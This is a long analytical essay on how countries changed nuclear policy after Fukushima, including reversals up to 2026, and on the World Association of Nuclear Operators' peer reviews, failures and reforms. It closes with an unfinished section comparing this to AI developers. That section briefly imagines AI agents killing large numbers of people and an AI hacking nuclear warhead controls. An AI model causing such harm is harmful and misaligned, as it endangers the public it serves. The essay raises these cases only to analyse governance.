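The countries that gave up nuclear power depended on it more than those that kept it. The gap was wider than these figures suggest, because Germany and Japan had shut many of their reactors during 2011. Belgium got more than half its electricity from nuclear plants and still confirmed its phase-out, though dependence may have affected the timing. It gave itself until 2025 and made the closures conditional on finding enough other electricity at a reasonable price.

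Bratt calls the evidence on the size of the industry inconclusive, but his figures on construction show a clearer difference. Countries in the phase-out group were building only two reactors, both in Japan, while China was building 26, Russia 11, India 6 and South Korea 3. A government that stops a half-built reactor has to write off money already spent, so it gives up much less by ruling out reactors nobody has started. Fraser and Aldrich similarly think sunk costs and national energy plans made big changes unlikely in East Asia. Protesters won new safety laws in Japan, South Korea and China, but an exit from nuclear power only in Taiwan. The construction figures partly reflect existing support for nuclear power, though, because governments that favour it also build more reactors.

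State ownership does not predict which countries restricted their operators. State companies ran the plants in China, Russia, France and Taiwan, and only Taiwan closed them. Private shareholders own most American plants, which stayed open, and the Belgian plants, most of which closed.

There is better evidence that the availability of other energy sources mattered. Canada's provinces make a useful comparison because they share a national regulator but make their own decisions about electricity. Ontario kept refurbishing its reactors after Fukushima. It also held public hearings on two new ones in March and April 2011, although environmental groups wanted to wait for studies of the accident. Quebec put off refurbishing its Gentilly-2 reactor. It had abundant hydroelectricity and did not need the plant, but public support for nuclear power there had also been only 17 to 23% for almost a decade,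 so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Cheap alternatives can also stop reactor construction, even without an accident. In the United States, the industry's lobby group expected no large new projects beyond the five reactors then going ahead. Bratt attributes this to low gas prices and flat demand for electricity. An American company that shelved a reactor in 2012 probably did not do so because of Fukushima.

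### Public opinion and democracy

Support for nuclear power was lower in the phase-out countries, and Bratt considers public opinion a good predictor of policy. His figures come from a 24-country poll that covered only four of the five phase-out countries and 16 of the other 30. Germany (21%) and Italy (19%) account for the whole difference. Support in Japan (41%) and Belgium (39%) was about average for the countries that carried on. Mexico kept its reactors even though only 18% of Mexicans supported nuclear power, fewer than in any phase-out country in the poll. The poll also took place more than two months after the accident, when some governments had already reacted and may have influenced the answers.

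All five phase-out countries were democracies, but 11 of the other 30 also had the best possible freedom score. Even among the freest countries, fewer than a third chose to give up nuclear power.

A statistical comparison of 90 countries, published in *Environmental Politics* in 2018, seems to suggest that democracy protects operators. The study used a new dataset to correlate nuclear policy after Fukushima with each country's political institutions, and added case studies of Germany and Japan. Countries with more "voice and accountability", meaning that citizens can choose and criticise their government, changed their nuclear programmes less, while countries with open media and stable politics changed them more. The accident did not change the general approach in some countries, including Vietnam, China and Russia. Makarin and colleagues, by contrast, found that democracies cut back most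 after Chernobyl.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies measured different things. The Chernobyl study counted reactors, all in countries that had nuclear plants at some time. The Fukushima study covered policy changes in 90 countries, though only 32 countries now produce nuclear electricity. A country with no plants can change its policy only by adopting, delaying or dropping a plan. Many democracies had also built little since the 1980s, so they had fewer projects left to cancel.

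Another problem is that the measures of democracy overlap. The World Bank's "voice and accountability" index includes freedom of the press, which overlaps heavily with media openness. When a calculation includes both measures, it estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. Voice could then have a negative effect and open media a positive one even if democracies as a whole changed policy more often. The result is therefore weak evidence that a democratic government will not restrict its operators. With Bratt's count, it suggests that a permanent phase-out is more likely in a democracy but still unusual there.

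Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, followed 12 established democracies for two years after the 2011 accident, using news agency reports, surveys, parliamentary records and editorials. They suggest that an accident is more likely to change policy when intense protest matches the views of the general public and has the backing of major political allies. Such protest is more likely where opponents of nuclear power already have an organisation and an existing dispute to build on. The researchers drew these hypotheses from the 12 cases and have yet to test them on others.

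Party politics can also distort the result, as in Italy. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi lost three other referendums on the day in 2011 that Italians rejected nuclear power. Bratt attributes the nuclear vote to both Fukushima and growing disenchantment with Berlusconi, who was caught up in scandals.

### Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany are a good pair for testing these explanations because in March 2011 both had coalition governments, led by the centre-right, that supported nuclear power. Germany had just extended the lives of its reactors. In Britain, which had last opened a nuclear plant in 1995, three consortia hoped to build 16 gigawatts of new plants. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) compares how the two countries reacted to the accident.

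Britain needed nuclear power less than Germany did, so dependence does not explain why Germany, rather than Britain, decided to phase it out. In 2009 Britain met 80% of its energy needs from domestic sources, compared with about 40% in Germany. Nuclear plants supplied 21% of Britain's electricity and 27% of Germany's.

The experts in the two countries did not disagree much either. The British government asked Mike Weightman, the chief nuclear inspector, to review the country's safety arrangements, and waited for his report. He found no reason to curtail operations at any plant and recommended gradual improvements. Skea and colleagues think this quick, independent review helped to prevent a decisive shift in public opinion. Germany's safety review was also largely favourable, but it changed very little because Merkel had announced the moratorium before it began. A good report could no longer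 calm people before the government acted.

Party positions differed more between Germany and Britain than expert opinion did. Germany's Social Democrats and Greens had opposed extending reactor lifetimes, so voters angry about the policy could switch to them. Christian Democrat leaders feared that a pro-nuclear policy would lose them votes and rule out any future coalition with the Greens. In Britain, Labour had also promoted new plants before it lost office in 2010. The Liberal Democrats, the junior partner in the new coalition, had campaigned against new plants but kept to the coalition agreement after Fukushima. British voters who wanted to punish the government over nuclear power therefore had no major party to switch to.

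Outside parliament, environmental groups in both Britain and Germany opposed nuclear power, but Greenpeace in Britain was concentrating on coal and Arctic oil. Developers there planned to build only next to existing plants, where local support was solid.

Germans had also come to believe that they could manage without nuclear power. The share who expected it to be a major source of energy in 30 years' time fell from 60% in 1991 to 26% in 2004. Renewables grew from 5% of German electricity in 1990 to 25% in the first half of 2012. The ethics commission's main argument for a phase-out was that less risky alternatives existed. In a British poll in summer 2011, 68% agreed that the country needed a mix of energy sources that included nuclear power. Support for new plants had weakened, but 36% were still in favour and 28% were against. Researchers have called this attitude "reluctant acceptance".

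Skea and colleagues also rate Britain, Germany and Japan on ten indicators, and describe the ratings as their own subjective view. Britain and Germany differ on every indicator except the independence of their regulators. The ratings are therefore a reasonable summary but a poor test, since any of the nine differences could explain the outcome. Adding Japan helps only a little. Its ratings match Germany's and differ from Britain's on three indicators: sensitivity to nuclear accidents, lack of nuclear weapons and existing plans for a phase-out. The phase-out plans cannot be a cause in Japan's case, because Japan made them after the accident.

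The comparison shows that dependence on nuclear power and the findings of safety experts are not enough to explain why countries responded differently. Party competition is the most convincing remaining explanation, because it also accounts for how quickly Merkel decided. The belief in alternatives to nuclear power probably explains why the German parties could then agree on a lasting exit.

Britain had not restricted its operators, but its projects suffered anyway because foreign companies were paying for them. RWE and E.ON withdrew from one consortium, Horizon, in March 2012 because Germany's restrictions were taking away their reactors there. Bratt attributes the decision to financing costs, but the two explanations are compatible, since a utility that loses reactors at home has less money to invest abroad. The Japanese company Hitachi bought Horizon that October, when its prospects at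 home were poor.

### Did Fukushima only strengthen existing tendencies?

Bratt argues that Fukushima accentuated existing political and economic conditions and, unlike Chernobyl, did not transform the industry. Governments still had the same reasons to want nuclear power, such as rising demand, energy security and climate change, and the same reasons to hesitate, such as cost and safety. He was disputing the view of Trevor Findlay, a scholar of nuclear policy who had warned in 2010 that a major accident anywhere "is a major accident everywhere" and could end the industry's revival.

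The figures support Bratt. Outside Japan, four of 34 countries, or about 12%, chose or confirmed a phase-out. The share of reactors was smaller. Before the accident, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium had 29 of the roughly 386 reactors outside Japan, or less than 8%. Both shares are close to the 10% chance of restrictions in the earlier worked example. At that chance, operators gain by paying for safety abroad only if they share the cost. But both shares come from a single accident and leave out milder measures such as China's pause and Europe's upgrades.

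His thesis is harder to apply to the countries that did restrict their operators. In 2009 Belgium postponed its phase-out and Italy announced a return to nuclear power. Germany extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, and a Swiss vote in February 2011 favoured replacing old reactors. All four countries were moving towards nuclear power when the accident happened, and all four then reversed course.

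Bratt can reply that these governments were resisting older and stronger tendencies, as Merkel's was. That is plausible, but nearly every democracy has had both supporters and opponents of nuclear power, and if either can count as the "existing tendency", the thesis will fit any result. A stricter version would predict that a country returns to a phase-out after an accident if it had decided on one before. Germany, Belgium and Italy fit that prediction, but Sweden, whose parliament overturned its 1980 phase-out decision in 2010, kept its reactors after Fukushima. In the 2011 poll 50% of Swedes still supported nuclear power, far more than in Germany or Italy, which suggests that an old decision matters only if many people still want it.

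### How long the penalty lasts

Several of these restrictions are now ending, at least in law. How much operators benefit depends on whether they still have plants to run.

Belgium passed its phase-out law in 2003, and in December 2011 the government decided to close three reactors by 2015. Parliament kept changing the dates, so no reactor closed until September 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government negotiated with Electrabel to run the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, until 2035. They restarted in 2025 after long overhauls. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025, but two older reactors still closed that autumn and winter, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

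Taiwan shut its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025, when its 40-year licence expired. The opposition Kuomintang (KMT) then pressed for a return to nuclear power. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that business groups joined in as fuel prices surged. By the end of August 2026, the gas bill of the state utility, Taipower, was more than NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) above its prewar level. The nuclear regulator finished reviewing Taipower's restart plan in September, according to *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

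On 28 November Taiwanese voters backed the use of nuclear power and an end to the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, with about 62% in favour in preliminary results (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Party competition had helped to close German reactors, but in Taiwan it pushed policy towards nuclear power. The KMT initiated the referendum, and in September it had demanded that President William Lai apologise for the phase-out (Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn*, 2026). However, the plant needs refurbishment and could take two years to restart (Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan votes to reopen door to nuclear power use*).

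Switzerland never set closing dates for its existing reactors, and four still run. The dispute is over its ban on new ones. In June 2026 parliament backed a government proposal to lift the ban (Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026)). Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a popular vote, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote is on 28 February 2027. The Greens and Social Democrats oppose lifting the ban, while the People's Party and the Radical-Liberals support it (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*). The Swiss Academy of Natural Sciences thinks a new plant could not supply electricity before 2050. If so, a ban that began with Fukushima would have helped to keep new reactors off the grid for almost 40 years, even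 if voters lift it.

Italy has the furthest to go. On 23 September 2026 its Senate gave final approval to a law on nuclear power, by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government 12 months to write the rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). It does not authorise any plant or choose any site. Public opinion seems to have changed. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites a June survey in which about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of plant, with support highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

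Anti-nuclear campaigners reply that these laws have produced very little. *Phasing out nuclear power* (de Rougemont and Debiez, 2026) points out that the Italian government had found no investors and that Engie did not want to run its Belgian reactors beyond 2035. It also says that the delays and losses of new French-designed reactors in France and Britain are the best argument against building more.

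The campaigners are right so far about new plants. None of the reversals in Belgium, Switzerland, Italy or Taiwan has led to the construction of a new reactor. Small modular reactors, which Italy prefers, may not change that soon. Industry estimates in the ABC News report range from €3 billion to €6 billion for one 300-megawatt unit, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. An adviser at ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, expects the new rules mainly to show that few private investors are interested. But the campaigners underrate decisions about existing plants. Doel 4 and Tihange 3 would have closed in 2025 and are now producing electricity, and Maanshan may follow.

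These cases suggest that a restriction does lasting damage once it has closed a plant or stopped a company from planning one. A government can extend a running reactor's life in a few years, but a country that has lost its plants, engineers and investors needs decades to replace them. The reversals also had little to do with operators' safety records. War and expensive fuel made nuclear power more valuable to governments, which had found it easier to give up when alternatives were cheap.

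Reversing a closure law does not necessarily compensate the operator, which may not even welcome the change. Engie spent two decades under a Belgian law that required it to close its reactors. It had planned for an end to the business and agreed to pay the state €15 billion so that the state would take over responsibility for its nuclear waste. The state now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones, so that it can keep some running longer and build new ones. The two sides have twice postponed their deadline, most recently to 12 December 2026, and World Nuclear News reports that they still disagree about the price. In October Prime Minister Bart De Wever prepared draft laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

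## Founding, powers and record of the World Association of Nuclear Operators

An operator that fears an accident abroad can try to reduce the risk only by influencing plants it does not own, under laws it cannot change. The treaties that followed Chernobyl gave operators no access to those plants, so in 1989 they founded WANO to arrange access themselves.

### A school for utilities

WANO grew out of a 1987 meeting of utility leaders in Paris, after which Lord Marshall led the preparations. The founding members signed its charter in Moscow on 15 May 1989. The organisers said nearly all of the 150 companies and state bodies then running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

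Although Europe was still divided, Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy, took part alongside Marshall, and the Chernobyl plant, which still had three working reactors, became a member. The British government sent nobody. An energy minister told Parliament that WANO was "independent of Government" but that he supported its aims (Hansard, 1989). That independence meant little in the Soviet Union, where a ministry ran the plants.

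Marshall told the opening session it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us" to do this, and he called the new body a school. Its members first wanted to exchange information on reactors faster, build a shared database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). They had not yet agreed to inspect one another's plants. Mitchell (2019), a later WANO chair, recalled in *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development* that members at first agreed only to let WANO share operating experience and information on events. The first peer review came three years after the founding, at the Paks plant in Hungary.

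Both newspapers reported a second purpose, to improve the industry's public image. Nuclear companies share an interest in this, because they lose plants when public opinion and politics turn against the industry. But it can conflict with the first purpose, since an association that wants its industry to look good has a reason to keep bad findings quiet.

### How WANO works

WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a London office that coordinates them. Most operators join the centre for their region. Until 2010 each country had only one ordinary voting member. Any company that owns or operates a nuclear plant can now join in its own right, according to World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety*.

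The oldest programme is the exchange of operating experience. Members must report faults and incidents that meet set criteria, and WANO's staff analyse them. WANO sends every member a report on what went wrong in the most serious ones, with recommendations. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, said in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that members must carry out the recommendations and that reviewers check whether they have.

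A peer review is more intrusive. The operator formally requests it, though members now have a duty to host reviews. A team of experts from other members' plants spends about two weeks on site, watching people work, reading technical documents and looking at areas such as maintenance, radiation protection and training. At the end they meet the company's management and write a frank report listing strengths and "areas for improvement", as World Nuclear News' *Safety milestone for WANO* describes. The confidential report goes to the operator, and WANO now returns after about two years to see what the operator has done in response.

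WANO also reviews every new reactor before it starts up. Prozesky said that if the team finds shortcomings, WANO requires the operator to correct them before loading fuel or starting the reactor. WANO probably has the most influence at this stage, because an inexperienced operator needs help from other operators.

WANO's powers depend on its members' consent, and it cannot fine a member or close its plant. Stricker (2012), in *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety*, a lecture he gave as WANO's chairman, called the association "a voluntary organisation" but listed about fifteen obligations for its members. These include hosting reviews, sending the chief executive to the closing meeting and accepting comments from other chief executives. He named no penalty for members that fail to meet them.

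Many of WANO's programmes follow the model of INPO, the American operators' inspection body, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. WANO copied INPO's inspections, but it has no equivalent of the mutual insurer and federal regulator that put pressure behind them. Its members answer to some thirty national regulators, several of them weak. The two bodies overlap in North America, and INPO's chief executive sits on WANO's governing board for Atlanta. WANO's *Atlanta Centre* page lists only 11 staff for more than 100 plants, while its *Paris Centre* page lists 157 staff, which suggests that INPO does most of the work in the Atlanta region. American plants therefore face both INPO's and WANO's inspections, while a badly run plant in a country with a weak regulator faces only WANO's, which have less pressure behind them.

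### What WANO missed at Fukushima

In April 2010, eleven months before the tsunami, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, told World Nuclear News why chief executives should care about one another's plants. He said that any one of them who did not believe in this "will risk the investment of every other." If plant owners thought this way, they should have been watching TEPCO.

TEPCO was a member of WANO, which had reviewed every operating nuclear plant in the world by the end of 2009, so its reviewers must have visited Fukushima Daiichi. But they looked mainly at how staff ran a plant day to day. After the accident, WANO acknowledged gaps in its coverage of emergency preparedness, severe accident management, on-site storage of used fuel and, to some extent, design. The failure at Fukushima Daiichi was largely one of design, because a single flood could destroy the backup power. A team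 could have spent two weeks there watching competent people work without noticing that weakness.

TEPCO also had warnings. In 1999 a flood disabled safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France, and European operators strengthened their defences. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, found that Japanese operators knew about Blayais and that TEPCO "could and should" have upgraded Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO also waited until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, to tell its regulator about a tsunami calculation it had made in 2008. The exchange of experience had brought the news from France to Japan, but WANO had no power to make TEPCO act on it, and the Japanese regulator did not use the power it had.

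WANO's leaders were unusually open about this in the months after the accident. In April its chairman, Laurent Stricker, told the journal Nature that the industry had been overconfident. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), he said WANO had applied the lessons of past disasters to reactor operation but not yet to design. Safety reviews also tended to assume that only one reactor would have an accident, although several on the same site could fail together.

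Felgate went further that August in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a lecture to young nuclear professionals in Oxford (Felgate, 2011). He put the question "Did WANO fail?" on one slide. On another, about whether operators should have been better prepared, he listed earlier floods, storms and earthquakes at nuclear plants, including the flood at Blayais, a 2004 tsunami at Madras and a 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant.

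His figures on WANO's own performance were poor:

- The goal was to review each plant every six years, but 21 plants had waited longer, some of them 10 to 13 years.
- About 30 reactors were "silent", meaning they reported no incidents at all.
- Of the most important events in 2010, 62% were directly related to experience the industry already had.
- Plant performance had stopped improving about five years earlier, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed.

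The last point is the most damaging. Companies that suffer for one another's failures need their weakest operators to improve, and after two decades of WANO the weakest were as far behind as ever.

According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, WANO's official position was that the Fukushima accident "was not a failure of WANO". That is fair on a narrow view of its job, because it had never undertaken to check flood defences. But operators had founded WANO so that no member's accident would again harm the rest, and a member had just had the worst accident in 25 years.

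### The reforms

WANO first responded to Fukushima on 17 March 2011, a week before EU leaders asked for the stress tests. It told all members to check whether their plants could cope with a flood, a complete loss of power and events beyond their design. Operators replied for every commercial reactor except those at Fukushima Daiichi and neighbouring Fukushima Daini. Felgate reported 218 cases in which equipment needed after an earthquake was not built to survive one, and 151 in which equipment for severe accidents was not stored properly. In 79 cases the equipment was missing or did not work. These figures came from the operators themselves. Felgate gave only totals, so people living near a plant could not learn whether it had any of these faults.

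On 30 March the governing board set up a commission of 14 senior executives under Tom Mitchell, the head of Ontario Power Generation in Canada. One of them came from EnBW, which had just lost the use of two reactors to the moratorium Germany imposed after the Fukushima accident. The members unanimously approved all of the commission's proposals at their general meeting in Shenzhen, China, on 25 October.

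Members agreed to more frequent reviews covering more subjects, and to corporate reviews, which examine whether decisions at a company's head office harm safety at its plants. Corporate reviews were a sensible response to Fukushima, where managers far from the site had put off acting on the tsunami calculation. WANO would also inspect its own offices, because the regional centres did not all work to the same standard.

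There is reasonable evidence that WANO did most of this. In January 2012, Butler reported in Nature on a plan to increase the staff from 140 to 415. In 2013 the journalist Will Dalrymple interviewed the new chairman, Jacques Regaldo, and the new managing director, and found the expansion well under way. Prozesky's account in EPRI Journal continues to 2017.

| Subject | Position in 2011 | Decision | What followed |
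|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of plants | Every six years, with 21 plants overdue | Every four years, with a follow-up halfway | Four-year cycle in place by 2017 |
| Scope of reviews | Mainly operation | Add emergencies, severe accidents, stored fuel and some design | Emergencies and severe accidents added by 2013, and reviews that take account of design begun by 2017 |
| Reviews of head offices | Not part of the programme | Every member within six years | Launched by 2013, then planned every six years |
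| Reviews of WANO's own offices | None | About every four years | First one in 2013, with the results kept secret |
| Grading | No common grade | Introduce an assessment | Confidential score to each chief executive by 2017 |
| Silent reactors | About 30 | Hold members to their obligations | None according to Regaldo in 2013, but "occasionally" some in 2017 |

In 2019 Mitchell, by then WANO's chair, quoted Prozesky as saying that WANO and its members had completed all twelve of the projects that came out of Fukushima and made about 6,000 safety improvements, or about 13 for each of the more than 460 reactors. The figure is hard to interpret because a new water pump and a revised checklist could each count as one improvement. It also comes from WANO, as does nearly everything known about the reforms. Prozesky had sounded less sure in 2017, when he said that some of the improvements "remain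 fragile" because cheap electricity in some countries had left operators short of money and less willing to finish the work.

The London office also gained authority to oversee the centres, because some people in the industry had complained that they applied WANO's programmes differently. A clean report means little if the centre that issued it is easier on its members than the others are.

### The reforms that did not happen

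Stricker made the most radical proposal of 2011 in the Nature interview: if an operator made no progress on the weaknesses reviewers had found, WANO should no longer have to keep them confidential. This would have given WANO a real sanction, because governments and neighbours would have heard about a negligent operator from its peers. The members did not adopt the proposal in Shenzhen.

Vladimir Asmolov, a Russian nuclear executive who was then WANO's president, said in June 2012 that the organization should publish its reviews. A year later Regaldo told Dalrymple that this would not happen soon. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," he said.

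Regaldo had a point, because reviewers learn a good deal from what staff tell them, and a control room operator will admit less if he expects to read his admissions in a newspaper. But Stricker's proposal would have exposed managers who had been told about a problem and left it alone, not anyone who had been candid. The need for candour also does not fully explain why WANO withheld the review of its own offices, which it could at least have published in summary.

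It is unclear whether WANO ever had other sanctions in mind. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011), an announcement reposted on a nuclear news blog, mentions "sanctions to apply for non-compliance" with the new review schedule. Mitchell's list of the twelve projects in 2019 mentions no such sanctions. *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that WANO still worked under strict confidentiality at the time of its September 2026 general meeting in Tokyo, which TEPCO co-hosted.

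### Help for the willing

WANO's defenders can point first to its membership, which includes every company in the world that runs a commercial nuclear plant, even those whose governments barely speak to each other. Self-regulation in other industries usually fails because the worst firms stay out. WANO's reviewers went to Iran's Bushehr plant in 2011, and no treaty has given foreign engineers such regular access to working reactors.

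But universal membership may partly reflect how little WANO can do to a member. The New York clearing house could expel a bank, cutting it off from emergency loans. An operator that left WANO would lose advice and information but keep its plant, its licence and its customers. Expulsion would also be self-defeating, because the other members would stop getting information about the plant that worried them most.

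The second argument is that plants run better than they used to. WANO's indicators, which include unplanned automatic shutdowns and the share of possible output that a plant can deliver, improved a great deal between 1990 and about 2005. Mitchell said that the margin of safety had grown overall despite Fukushima. WANO probably deserves some of the credit, but operators had other reasons to improve. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and national regulators were learning from accidents too. The indicators mostly measure frequent, minor trouble, so they are weak evidence of how well a plant is defended against a flood that comes once in a thousand years.

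The case against WANO is that a confidential, voluntary review cannot discipline a weak operator in another country. Fukushima fits that criticism well, and so do the plants that went more than ten years without a review. Stricker came close to conceding the point in December 2012, when he told a ministerial conference near Fukushima that safety "is as strong as the weakest Operator" (Stricker 2012, *A stronger need for safety, a stronger need for WANO*). He also warned of complacent operators and of others that isolated themselves. WANO depends on requests and persuasion, so it will have least effect on those two groups.

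WANO's September 2012 agreement with the IAEA may have helped slightly. The two bodies now exchange reviewers, coordinate their visits and share some information, including WANO's recommendations after serious events, but the IAEA, like WANO, cannot close a plant.

Secrecy also limits how much WANO can help its careful members, who need an inspection that outsiders can see and believe. WANO said in 2011 that simply knowing such a body exists "has to, in our opinion, have a positive effect on public confidence." That seems optimistic, since German operators had WANO reviews and still had to close their plants.

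Shared fate seems to have moved operators to act. They set WANO up after Chernobyl and more than doubled its staff after Fukushima. They did not always need an accident. In February 2010, when they expected a building boom and had a great deal of money at stake, they voted to put more chief executives on the board and to have every new reactor reviewed before it started up. But they did not give WANO power over themselves, which is what the free-rider problem would predict, since each operator would like the others to be policed without being policed itself. Fear also wears off, and in 2017 Prozesky asked how the industry could keep improving "as the memory of Fukushima fades". The reforms have made WANO a better inspector, but it cannot enforce its findings itself or be sure that anyone else will.

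### Russian members since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which set one member's government against another member's plants, completed the move of Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, from WANO's Moscow Centre to its Paris Centre. Energoatom had belonged to the Moscow Centre since 1989, but in 2019 it arranged for the Paris Centre to carry out its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion, WANO's board moved the company and all its plants to Paris, as Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reported.

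The Chernobyl plant, which is closed but still a member, followed in July. Russian troops had seized it on the way to Kyiv. In Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), its managers wrote that their last reason for leaving was that the Moscow Centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's actions.

The harder case was Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant and the one whose safety most worried other operators, which Russian forces had held since March. In October 2022 WANO's board resolved that "every effort" be made to let the staff work safely, and that no member's plant should become isolated from the industry. The chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said that WANO would normally have sent a peer review immediately but could not do so until its people would be safe. World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*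 reports that he instead backed the IAEA's attempt to create a protected zone. WANO is an association of companies and could hardly have done more while an army held the plant.

The war has also limited reviews at Ukraine's other plants. In late 2025, three of them carried out what Energoatom (2026) calls a "WANO-style self-evaluation", and WANO was to begin closer monitoring in 2026 as far as martial law allowed.

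WANO did not expel or suspend its Russian members. The head of Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear plants, is still on the board for the Moscow Centre, according to WANO's *Governance and structure*. The centre's chairman, who runs the Armenian plant, attended the governing board's meeting in Budapest in October 2025, according to Armenian NPP's *Participation in the Meetings of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO)* (2025). Ordinary technical work also continues. In April 2026 staff from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus met at Novovoronezh to compare how they keep repair documents, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026).

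But the Moscow Centre has become less international. Hungarian and Czech plants used to belong to it, and in 2012 an executive of the Finnish company Fortum sat on its board. Operators from all three countries now belong to the Paris Centre. The Moscow Centre's remaining members are mostly Russian or run reactors that Russia supplied. Their reviewers may be competent, but some of these companies depend on Russia for fuel and spare parts, and their reviewers have more reason to avoid offending their hosts.

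In the summer of 2026, a 13-person team from WANO's Moscow Centre spent two weeks reviewing the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant in the Russian Arctic, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026). Rosatom, the state company that owns the plant, then announced that the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The plant's director said the findings put it on a par with the best in Russia. Both statements may be true, but outsiders cannot check them because WANO keeps its reports confidential. This lets an operator publicise a good result, or only the good parts of a mixed one.

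Russia's place in other nuclear bodies is similarly disputed. RUSI's *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence institute, examines a Russian-chaired forum where national regulators assess new reactor designs. The other members are Rosatom's customers or have shown serious interest in becoming customers. The commentary finds Russia's leadership in such bodies alarming and calls for a review of its role. But it accepts that Russia should stay a member, partly because an accident could affect other countries whatever their politics. That reasoning is even stronger for WANO, since its members run the reactors. If WANO expelled Rosenergoatom, the Russian reactors would keep running, and operators elsewhere would lose one of their few remaining ways to learn how well those reactors are run.

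## Would an AI disaster abroad bring restrictions at home? The argument step by step

Nuclear operators founded WANO because they expected to suffer for one another's accidents. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) companies to do so too. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, warned that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had set back nuclear power. When Anthropic, an AI company, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it listed "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" among the risks to investors, even if its own models did no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, and frontier developers are the companies that build them.

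The full argument has five premises:

1. People recognise that AI caused the disaster.
2. The public in other countries blames AI developers in general, rather than one company or one country.
3. Governments in those countries can restrict their own developers.
4. They choose to do so, despite rivalry with other states.
5. Developers foresee this and police one another.

A blameless developer loses money only if the first four steps are all true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%. Self-policing depends on what developers expect, so they might guard against restrictions that would never come, or ignore a real threat.

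*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is used throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and that private organisations do much of the work on it. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

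### Would people know that AI did it?

The easiest disaster to recognise would be the failure of a well-known company's product. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that a big technology company releases an AI agent, a system that acts on its own. Customers install it in household devices, military equipment and critical infrastructure, and a group of these agents kills large numbers of people. Everybody would know which company had sold the agents, and its records might also show what they had done.

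Another commenter on the post describes a much less clear case, in which a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts think an AI hacked the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows which AI was responsible. Such a delay could decide whether restrictions follow. By contrast, the Swedes traced Chernobyl's fallout to a reactor within hours, and Merkel acted three days into the Fukushima accident.

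A pandemic would be even harder to trace. If a terrorist used a model to help design a virus, the virus might look like a natural one. Researchers still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. The developer might have deleted the relevant conversations or prefer not to look for them. A careful terrorist would use a model that runs on his own computer, where no company keeps records. Cyberattacks are somewhat easier to trace, because the speed of an attack can show that AI agents carried it out, though not which model they used.

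However, the argument requires only that many people believe AI was responsible, and people often form such beliefs before there is enough evidence, as many Swedes did about the dead seals of 1988. A public that already distrusted AI might not wait for an investigation. People are therefore likely to blame AI when a commercial system fails dramatically. They are less likely to do so when someone has used AI as a weapon, because they can blame that person instead.

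### Whom would they blame?

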